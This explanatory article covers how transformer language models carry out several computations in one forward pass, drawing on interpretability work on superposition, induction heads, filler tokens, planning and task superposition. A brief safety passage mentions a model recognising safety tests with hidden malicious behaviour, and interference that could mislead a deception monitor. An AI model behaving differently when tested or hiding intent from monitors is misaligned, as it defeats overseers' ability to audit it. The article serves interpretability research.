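# How a neural network can run several computations in one forward pass

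## What a forward pass is and why running several computations in it is puzzling

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by weights set during training. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output. In a language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, a forward pass takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The model writes a paragraph by running many forward passes, one after another.

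A single forward pass seems able to do more than one computation. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-3 70B a prompt containing addition examples, with answers variously written in numerals, English, French and Spanish. The model put appreciable probability on the correct sum in more than one of these forms. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model told to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted correctly, its internal activity encoded words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

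Nobody has fully shown how a neural network runs several computations in one forward pass. Understanding why it is odd that a network can do this at all requires knowing roughly what happens inside a pass.

### From tokens to a prediction

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table that assigns it a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small enough to take apart, the vector has 768 entries. It is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: one vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. The stream does no processing of its own. It holds a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues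 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector from the table, and the two terms in the bracket are whatever the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, most of which folds into the neighbouring weights.)

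Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get three short vectors, a query, a key and a value, often with 64 or 128 entries each. It then scores the current position and each earlier one by taking the dot product of the current position's query with that position's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. All the heads in a layer do this in parallel.

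The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons has one weight vector $r$ for reading from the stream $x$ and another, $w$, for writing to it. The neuron takes the dot product of $r$ with $x$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds $g(r \cdot x)\,w$ to the stream. In the original transformer, $g$ was the ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A constant called the bias, added to the dot product, sets the level at which the neuron switches on. Many newer models use gated variants instead of the ReLU.

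After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and softmax turns the scores into the next-token distribution.

Some models have more than one stream. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a design with several streams per token, in which learned weights control which streams a layer reads, how the streams mix and where new output goes. Interpretability research still treats a single stream as standard.

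### Features, readouts and circuits

Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space rather than as a single neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction in that model became active when the input named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, including in other languages, or showed a picture of it. When researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

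If a unit vector $u$ is the direction of a feature, the dot product $u \cdot x$, called a readout, measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation $x$. The network's components compute readouts in the same way, since a neuron's vector $r$ is a direction and a head's query matrix is a stack of directions. However, Barez and colleagues list representations that a single direction describes badly, including some that spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the linear account as an approximation that works in some settings.

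A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable function. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, a later head, called the induction head, matches B against that information, attends to the position of C, and raises the score of C as the next token. These two kinds of head are enough to do this in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Circuits in larger models are messier, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

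### Tools for looking inside

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with one from another run to see what effect it has. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of recording a model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then running the model on "The Colosseum is in" with, for example, one MLP's output replaced by the recorded one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that MLP carries information about the landmark. The test detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses whatever handles English or the fact that the sentence is about a location.

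Ablation removes a component or a direction, typically by overwriting it with zeros or its average value. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) deleted a two-dimensional subspace from the residual stream of six models, which destroyed 82–96% of their capacity for induction. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret because some models contain backup heads that take over much of a head's function when it is disabled, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

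Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranked list of tokens. Comparing these lists across layers often shows how a prediction develops. The method assumes that the middle layers represent information in the same directions as the last layer. Where they don't, the list can be misleading or meaningless.

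### Why the computations ought to collide

Everything a model computes at a position goes into the same vector, called the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so nearly 37,000 neurons write into 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and so do those in later layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

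GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which writes into a 64-dimensional subspace. Two of these subspaces can easily be separate, but only twelve fit into the model's 768 dimensions without overlapping, so some must overlap.

The damage that overlap can do shows up already in two dimensions. Let one computation write a signal of strength $a$ along the unit vector $u$, and another a signal of strength $b$ along the unit vector $v$, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The stream then holds $x = a\,u + b\,v$, and a component that reads along $u$ gets

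$$u \cdot x = a + b\cos\theta$$

At 90 degrees the cosine is zero, so the readout is exactly $a$. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so the readout is $a + b/2$, and the readout along $v$ is $b + a/2$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the two readouts are 3 and 2 at 90 degrees, but 4 and 3.5 at 60 degrees. Someone who saw only the 4 could not tell that a quarter of it came from $b$.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), following earlier work, defines two feature directions as interfering when their dot product is not zero. For simultaneous computation, the interference that matters is the error that one computation's activity causes in another. This error requires both overlapping directions and simultaneous activity. If $b$ is zero, the readout of $a$ is correct at any angle.

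With only two signals in the plane, a component can still recover $a$ exactly by reading along a direction at right angles to $v$, suitably scaled, so that $b$ drops out. This method fails when there is a third signal, because no direction in the plane is at right angles to two others unless those two lie on one line. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a network with more features than dimensions cannot keep them all orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks will still store the extra features, with some interference between them. This is called superposition.

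Nonlinearity makes the error worse by turning a slightly wrong number into a separate false signal. Suppose a neuron reads along $u$ and outputs only the amount by which its reading exceeds 3.5. With $a = 3$ it should output zero, but in the 60-degree arrangement it reads 4 and outputs 0.5. It adds this output to the stream along its own writing direction, where every later layer can read it.

The second source of collision is the weights. A forward pass loads the same weights whether the task is arithmetic or French. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) argues that real circuits are very unlikely to have perfectly separate weights, because that would limit how many circuits fit into a given number of parameters.

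Measurements on language models also suggest that different tasks run largely through the same parts, at least at the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits made of these components for six tasks in five models, then ablated them. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit; with a second method for finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. The shared parts are mostly MLP blocks, though, and each block contains thousands of neurons. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, ablation hurt the intended task far more than the others. Some of the apparent sharing may also come from the method used to find the circuits. On a scale from 0 (disjoint) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits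 for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### What is open

The simple arithmetic says that computations in one pass should contaminate each other, and the behaviour says that they often come through well enough to be useful. That leaves three things to find out:

- Which mechanism carries the computations? They might run in separate circuits, or be the mixed output of one mechanism under a blended instruction, or share components along nearly orthogonal directions, or pass through a small common workspace.
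- What keeps the interference low enough for each result to survive?
- Which experiments could tell the mechanisms apart, given that several of them predict the same output?

A result from Xiong and colleagues shows why the third question matters. They reproduced mixed answers by inserting a weighted average of two internal task representations into a model, which seems to strongly support the idea of a blended instruction. But the model gave more probability to irrelevant answers with the inserted average than with a real mixed prompt, so they concluded that averaging does not fully explain the effect.

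The answers matter for AI safety because one hope behind interpretability is to read a model's reasoning from its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in some safety tests the activations encoded words like "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test, and that ablating these representations could reveal hidden malicious behaviour. An auditor who relies on such a reading has to know that it comes from the right concept. If the direction for deception sat at 60 degrees to the direction for writing fiction, a deception monitor would register a half-strength signal every time the model drafted a story.

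The opposite mistake is to miss a computation. An auditor might trace how a model computes a sum, confirm every step by patching between two prompts with different numbers, and explain the arithmetic correctly. But those tests would not detect a second computation that ran identically on both prompts.

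## What counts as several computations at once

DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese language model, uses about 37 billion of its parameters on every token, so in a trivial sense any forward pass consists of billions of computations. The interesting claim is narrower. Suppose a model works out a sum while it copies an unrelated sentence. For this to count as two computations at once, four things should be true:

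- The network evaluates two different functions of its input, $f$ and $g$, and the value of one does not settle the value of the other.
- It evaluates both in the same forward pass.
- An experimenter can disturb either one inside the network without disturbing the other.
- An experimenter can recover both values, from the output or from the activations.

Separate disturbance is the most demanding of these. Let $h$ be the activations on an input $x$, and let $R_f$ and $R_g$ be readouts that return $f(x)$ and $g(x)$. There should be an intervention $I_f$, such as patching in a few activations from a run on another input $x'$, for which

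$$R_f(I_f(h)) = f(x') \quad\text{and}\quad R_g(I_f(h)) = g(x)$$

There should also be an intervention that changes $g$ without changing $f$. In the example, one patch would change only the sum and another only the sentence. Real interventions are never perfectly selective, so in practice the condition is met to a greater or lesser degree.

Recovering information from a model with a probe would be too weak a test by itself. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the task doesn't require the model to work anything out in advance.

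### Several routes to one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, can add 36 and 59 in one pass. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how it does this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, few of which are active on any one input, then mapped which features influenced which others for this sum.

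The map shows two paths. On one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths meet near the output, and 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Rough size and last digit are different functions, since 85 and 95 share a last digit while 92 and 95 are about the same size. There is also some evidence that the last digit can be changed without affecting the rough size. The feature for 6 + 9 is active when the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is in the same decade. A complete test would also change the decade and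 check that the last digit stayed 5.

So the addition plausibly counts as two computations that serve one answer. Asking the model would not have revealed this, because when the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason: the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do them in its activations without such a guide. The map may also be incomplete, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given and produced satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

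Copying text is a better-tested example. The induction heads described earlier copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words, which they call concept induction heads. They searched for these heads using repeated sequences that end in a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took one head's output at the position just before the word and patched it into a run where the first half of the prompt held different tokens. If this raised the probability of "ax" one step later, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They used a similar test with random tokens to find the heads that copy only the next token. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked near the top on both tests.

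Feucht and colleagues then ablated each set of heads. In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. Removing the token heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either set of heads can do this alone. An experimenter who tested only the copying of English words would have concluded that neither set did anything.

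With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it exactly: it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results for a fourth model, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear-cut.

The token and concept routes are both active in the same forward pass. In the intact Llama-2-7b, at a single position just before a repeated "windowpane", token heads attend to the first piece of the word while concept heads attend to the last. These attention patterns are evidence against the possibility that the concept route only starts up when the token heads are ablated, like the backup heads that complicate other ablations.

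A translation experiment in the same paper comes closest to meeting the whole definition. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of the concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then often produced the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. They also patched the outputs of the function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples demonstrate, from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. This time the model kept the word from the German prompt but gave it in English. Choosing the word and choosing the language are different functions. The experiment changed each without changing the other, and a single answer shows the results of both.

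However, two computations can share some parts and still be disturbed separately. In both Llama models, the top-scoring concept head was also the top-scoring function-vector head, by a large margin.

### Successive steps of one computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in the computation between the prompt and the answer. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

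Finding Texas and then finding its capital are therefore two steps of one computation. The second step needs the result of the first, so the two are not independent, and any disturbance of the state carries through to the city. Another pair of functions in the same pass comes much closer to meeting the definition. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left largely intact the features that push the output towards naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. Whether a pass contains one computation or two depends on which pair of functions the experimenter compares.

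Even a simple question can involve three ingredients of this kind. When a prompt asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues could change the operation (from antonym to synonym), the word (from "small" to "hot") or the language, and the answer changed accordingly. To change the operation, though, they had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation.

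A forward pass can end up holding several results that it produced one after another, and this order can be seen in the layers. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 systems of equations to solve with no written working. At the position where the model had to reply, the logit lens showed the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

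### One computation with a mixed output

Two likely answers in a model's output need not come from two computations. Suppose a single feature writes a signal of strength $s$ along a direction $w$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the unembedding vectors of two tokens, their logits change by

$$\Delta z_1 = s\,(u_1 \cdot w) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta z_2 = s\,(u_2 \cdot w)$$

When the two dot products are equal, changing $s$ affects both tokens equally. The output is a mix of the two tokens, but $s$ is the only quantity that can be disturbed.

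Real models seem to contain such features. Hanna and Ameisen studied how models choose between "a" and "an", and suggest that much of the influence on the output flows through features that activate when an article is needed and make both words more likely. Xiong and colleagues got mixed answers from prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. Those answers could have a similar origin, so they don't by themselves show that the model ran several tasks.

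Computations are harder to count when a model looks for a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". An experimenter can suppress the "rabbit" features and get "habit" instead, so the two candidates are separable. But both came from the same search for a rhyme, so by the definition the model ran one function that returned two values.

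### Work at other token positions

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in the same pass, each in its own residual stream. It could look up one fact at one token and another at a later token, and positions after both could collect the results. This meets the same-pass condition and avoids most of the collision problem, because the two results don't have to share a vector until a later computation uses both.

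The cleanest tests use filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could use filler on certain tasks. The commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from it, but newer models do. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer, and nonsense Latin worked equally well.

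Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to examine what DeepSeek V3 computes on the filler dots. They asked it questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The first number appeared at early dots, the second at later dots, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. Without filler, the sum was readable at the answer position, but the two numbers were faint and not clearly separated.

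To test whether the model used these numbers, the researchers copied the stored attention keys and values from one prompt into another that shared one number and differed in the other. With 50 dots, copying the whole filler region moved the answer implied by the new first number from 88th to 18th place in the model's ranking. Copying only the 12 positions where that number was readable produced 93% of this shift, while copying the other 41 had little effect. Copying the second number's own positions gave much the same result. The test shows that each number had its own place, but it does not directly show that copying one left the other intact, because the paired prompts always shared the other number.

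The effect on the final output was weaker than one might expect from the rankings. In a simpler task with one fact to retrieve and 100 dots, the model gave the transplanted answer outright only 13% of the time.

If the filler dots are in the prompt, the model processes them all in one forward pass. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, also benefits from dots it writes itself, but each of those dots takes a new pass. If "at once" means "in the same pass", nearly the same work would count as simultaneous when the user types the dots and as successive when the model does. The definition is therefore broader than the case that is hardest to explain, in which two computations run in one pass at one position and share a single residual stream.

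### Work for later tokens

At each position, a model has to predict the next token, but later positions can also read its activations. If it also prepares something for those positions, it is doing two jobs in one stream. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why activations contain information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it may help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well. Only pre-caching can satisfy the definition, because breadcrumbs involve a single computation with two uses.

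The difference has its origin in training. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss (the prediction error) at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the copy of the weights at work at position $i$. The total gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ reward work that helps immediately, and those with $j > i$ reward work that helps later. Wu and colleagues trained without the $j > i$ terms and call this myopic training. The resulting increase in loss, the myopia gap, measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

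They first built a task that should be nearly impossible without it. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p \\ x_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second input signals which case applies. The efficient strategy is to compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ immediately, even though the current position doesn't need it, and let later positions add up the stored values. A model that waits has to compute ten sines at once. With $p = 0.3$, a normally trained two-layer transformer reached a loss of 0.003, while a myopic one reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Normal training still did clearly better at $p = 0.01$, where any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. Linear probes found $\sin(10\,x_n)$ in the normal model after its first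 layer. The probes could not have computed it from $x_n$, since the two have almost no linear relationship.

The gap between normal and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary language. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. Cutting off all information from earlier tokens raised the loss to 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what small models do. They also found that the gap grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

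In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later trained tiny models on children's stories and measured losses of 2.53 under normal training and 3.29 under myopic training. That gap is six times the one in GPT-2, though the texts differ too much for a direct comparison. They also added a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position will also appear at positions where it doesn't help.

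Rofin and colleagues then turned to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model too expensive to retrain. They ablated one feature at a time at position $i$ and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ measures how far the ablation changes the model's prediction of token $j$. A high $Q$ suggests pre-caching. Features with very high or very low $Q$ often concerned code and other formal text. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead, and it relied less on high-$Q$ features than on low-$Q$ ones. So the fact that a future word can be read from the activations is poor evidence that the model pre-cached it. A model can still pre-cache other things, such as the structure of a program, without storing a guess at any particular word.

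Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which changing a supposed plan changed the text. In the carrot couplet, the features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues could change the final word only by steering there. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When they injected a planned word into 25 other poems, the line ended with it 70% of the time. The model also has to choose the first word of the new line at the line break, so it seems to handle an immediate word and a distant one at the same position. The model may not usually plan this way, since planned-word features appeared in only about half the poems they examined.

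Hanna and Ameisen also looked for this kind of planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted something as a plan only if it both caused the later word and shaped the words before it. At short range, the largest model met both conditions. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it had features for "accountant" that helped it choose "an" over "a", and suppressing such features made "an" less likely. The two smallest models always chose "a". In couplets, steering the larger models towards a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than those in the original line had.

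How far ahead models prepare seems to depend on the task as well as on their size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before the first output token mostly concerned the next few tokens on artificial grammars, but reached much further ahead when the model had to find a path. *LightMTP* (2026) studied models also trained to predict several future tokens, and found that looking further ahead eventually made their next-token prediction worse, as one would expect if the two tasks compete for the same capacity. It divided the loss in next-token quality by the gain in future-token prediction, and this ratio was about a hundred times higher for two existing methods than for the best new one.

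### Candidate mechanisms

Researchers have at least six ideas to choose from in explaining how one pass can do, or appear to do, several things:

- Separate circuits: each computation runs in its own heads and neurons, as verbatim copying and word-level copying largely appear to.
- A blended task vector: a task vector is an activation vector that makes a model perform a task without examples. If a prompt produces an average of two such vectors, a single mechanism could follow the averaged instruction and give a mixed output, which would not be two computations at all.
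- Near-orthogonal channels: the computations share heads and neurons but write along directions that barely overlap.
- Shared early stages that split late: one piece of work feeds several uses. When Claude 3.5 Haiku evaluates (4 + 5) * 3, its features for 4 + 5 push the output towards "9" and also supply the multiplication that produces 27.
- Taking turns across layers: one computation uses the earlier layers and another the later ones, so they are never active in the same components together.
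- Spreading work over token positions: different computations run in different residual streams, as the two atomic numbers do on DeepSeek's dots.

A network can combine these arrangements. DeepSeek V3 spreads the two numbers across positions and adds them in the late layers. Claude's two addition paths start from the same digits, separate in the middle and join again at the answer. Any of these arrangements could also include a small shared workspace that collects results from circuits that otherwise interact little.

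## One prompt, several tasks: mixed answers and mixed task vectors

Either separate circuits or a blended task vector could make a model answer one question in several ways at once. The easiest way to produce this behavior is to mix examples of several tasks in one prompt. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Usually all the examples show the same task. Xiong and colleagues shuffled together examples of three or four tasks, added a new input, and measured how much probability the model gave to each task's answer.

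The model gives substantial probability to the correct answers of several tasks, a result called task superposition. Despite the similar name, this differs from the superposition of features described earlier, because it appears in the model's output and feature superposition concerns directions inside the network.

### Four sets of tasks

The main experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 72B, with 100 prompts for each of four sets of tasks. Every prompt contained 20 examples of each task in random order. A model that followed the mix exactly would therefore assign each task's answer a probability of 25% with four tasks and 33% with three.

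| Input | Tasks mixed in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers to add | Give the sum in numerals, English, French or Spanish | Llama-3 favoured numerals and Qwen-1.5 favoured English; GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| A country | Give its capital, its continent or its name capitalised | GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital |
| Two numbers joined by "@" | Copy the first, copy the second or add them | Very little probability went to wrong answers |
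| A word | Give its first or last letter, in lower or upper case | All three models gave the last-letter answers almost nothing, and wrong answers got a lot |

In every set, each model gave a non-negligible median probability to at least two tasks.

Some of the four sets are better evidence of simultaneous computation than others. By the earlier definition, the value of one function must not determine the value of the other. The addition set fails this requirement, because anyone who knows that the sum is 174 can write it in French. The first and last letters of a word are independent, but the models almost ignored the last letter, which leaves mainly the first letter in upper and lower case. The set with two numbers and an "@" is the most convincing, because whichever two answers got the probability, neither determines the other, and the models made few errors.

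### What the first token of an answer requires

For "91 + 83", the four correct answers were "174", "one hundred and seventy-four", "cent soixante-quatorze" and "ciento setenta y cuatro". Xiong and colleagues report that Llama-3 70B assigned these answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22, leaving about 0.02 for all other outputs. If these figures follow the paper's task order, the numeral answer got about half the probability, and the Spanish answer got about twice as much as the French one.

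Most of these answers are several tokens long, but the model predicts one token at a time. The researchers therefore scored an answer with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$P(u_1, \dots, u_N \mid \text{prompt}) = P(u_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \prod_{j=2}^{N} P(u_j \mid \text{prompt}, u_1, \dots, u_{j-1})$$

Only the first factor comes from the position where all four tasks compete, because at later positions the answer has already begun in one language.

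The model therefore doesn't need to work out all four answers in full at the first position. Every French number from 100 to 199 begins with "cent", and "one" and "ciento" cover nearly the same range in English and Spanish. To give these words probability, the model only has to know that the sum is between 100 and 199. It can work out "soixante-quatorze" later. For the numeral, it needs the whole sum immediately, because "174" is a single token in Llama-3's vocabulary. The evidence at the first position is thus for one exact sum and a choice of four ways to begin writing it.

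After writing the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task. That token becomes part of its input, and after "cent" only the French answer makes sense. The finished text therefore shows one task done correctly and no trace of the other three. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse and list it as a limitation, because ordinary text generation cannot use the other answers. Some decoding methods try to keep several continuations going by feeding the model a blend of token embeddings instead of a single token.

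### Does the formula describe a mechanism?

Xiong and colleagues summarise the behaviour with a formula:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the probability of this output if the model were doing one particular task. The second is the weight the prompt gives to that task. If a model adding in French would almost certainly answer "cent soixante-quatorze", then a probability of 0.11 for that answer means French had a weight of about 0.11.

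The researchers call this an oversimplified mental model, and as it stands it describes only behaviour. One can choose task weights afterwards to fit almost any mix of correct answers. The formula also doesn't specify how the network produces the mix. The network could run four computations and weight their results, or run one computation under a mixed instruction.

The formula can be tested if something fixes the weights in advance, such as the number of examples of each task. Xiong and colleagues tried this with a small GPT-2 model of about 86 million parameters that they trained from scratch. Its inputs were strings of eight different characters, and its eight tasks were to return the first character, the second, and so on. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task, but the test prompts mixed examples of returning the second character with examples of returning the sixth.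 With equal numbers of examples, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%, and when they varied the proportions, the probabilities changed accordingly. Another model, trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly when they mixed "add 2" with "add 6".

A model can therefore learn to mix tasks without ever seeing a mixed prompt in training. The result is also evidence against reading $P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$ in the formula as the model's estimate of which single task produced the whole prompt. Suppose that 30 examples show one task and 20 show another, and that each example is 100 times less likely under the wrong task than under the right one. By Bayes' rule, the prompt favours the first task by a factor of $100^{30-20}$, or $10^{20}$, so the second answer should practically disappear. A 60/40 split would make sense if each example in a prompt could come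 from a different task, but no training prompt mixed tasks. The model behaved more as if it were averaging over the examples.

The same dependence on counts can lead a model to do the wrong task. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) mixed examples of two simple tasks with examples of the two combined, then gave models a query that required the combination. The more examples of the first simple task the prompt had, the more often models did only that task. The results suggest that a model's chance of doing a task is proportional to the number of examples of it, even when the query calls for something else.

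Larger models follow the proportions more closely. Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 60 examples spread over six tasks: repeat a two-digit number, negate it, add 1, subtract 1, double it or square it. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most likely outputs. This count generally rose with model size, although the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion one on one of the three mixtures. The count is generous, because a model that can only approximate the original number would tend to rank nearby numbers highly and get credit for adding and subtracting 1.

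They also compared the probabilities of the correct answers, $\mathcal{P}$, with the tasks' shares of the examples, $\mathcal{D}$, using the KL divergence:

$$KL(\mathcal{P}\,\|\,\mathcal{D}) = \sum_x \mathcal{P}(x)\log\frac{\mathcal{P}(x)}{\mathcal{D}(x)}$$

The divergence is zero for a perfect match and about 0.18 for the four answers to "91 + 83". For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, it was small whether the examples were spread evenly across the tasks, half of them showed one task, or the tasks' shares alternated between 25% and 8.3%.

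### A construction with one head per task

A transformer could produce such a mix by really running every task, as Xiong and colleagues proved. Their Theorem 1 states that a seven-layer transformer with $K$ heads per attention layer can perform $K$ tasks in superposition and weight them according to the examples in the prompt. They prove it by choosing the weights by hand. For a single task $g$, the network works as follows:

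1. An attention head marks the positions that hold the examples' answers. It does this by moving a flag from each "=" to the next token.
2. An MLP applies $g$ to the example's input, using a sum of ReLU neurons to approximate the function. A head moves the result to the position of the example's actual answer $y$, where the network computes the difference $g(x) - y$.
3. Another MLP adds up the sizes of the entries in this difference to get a total $z$, then computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - Cz)$ with a large constant $C$. The result is 1 if the example fits the task and 0 if it clearly does not.
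4. A head averages these ones and zeros over all the examples. The average, $p$, is the share of the examples that fit the task.
5. The network applies $g$ to the new input and multiplies the result by roughly $p$.

To handle $K$ tasks, the construction puts $K$ copies of this network side by side. Each copy has its own heads, neurons and block of entries in the residual stream, and the weights between blocks are zero. When a prompt contains 20 examples of each of three tasks, each copy computes the fraction of examples that fit its task, which is a third, and scales its answer accordingly.

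This is the purest form of the separate-circuits hypothesis. The circuits share nothing, so they cannot interfere, but the residual stream has to be $K$ times as wide. The theorem gives the width as $\mathcal{O}(d + \log(mn))$, without the factor of $K$, where $d$ is the size of the inputs, $m$ is the number of examples and $n$ is their length.

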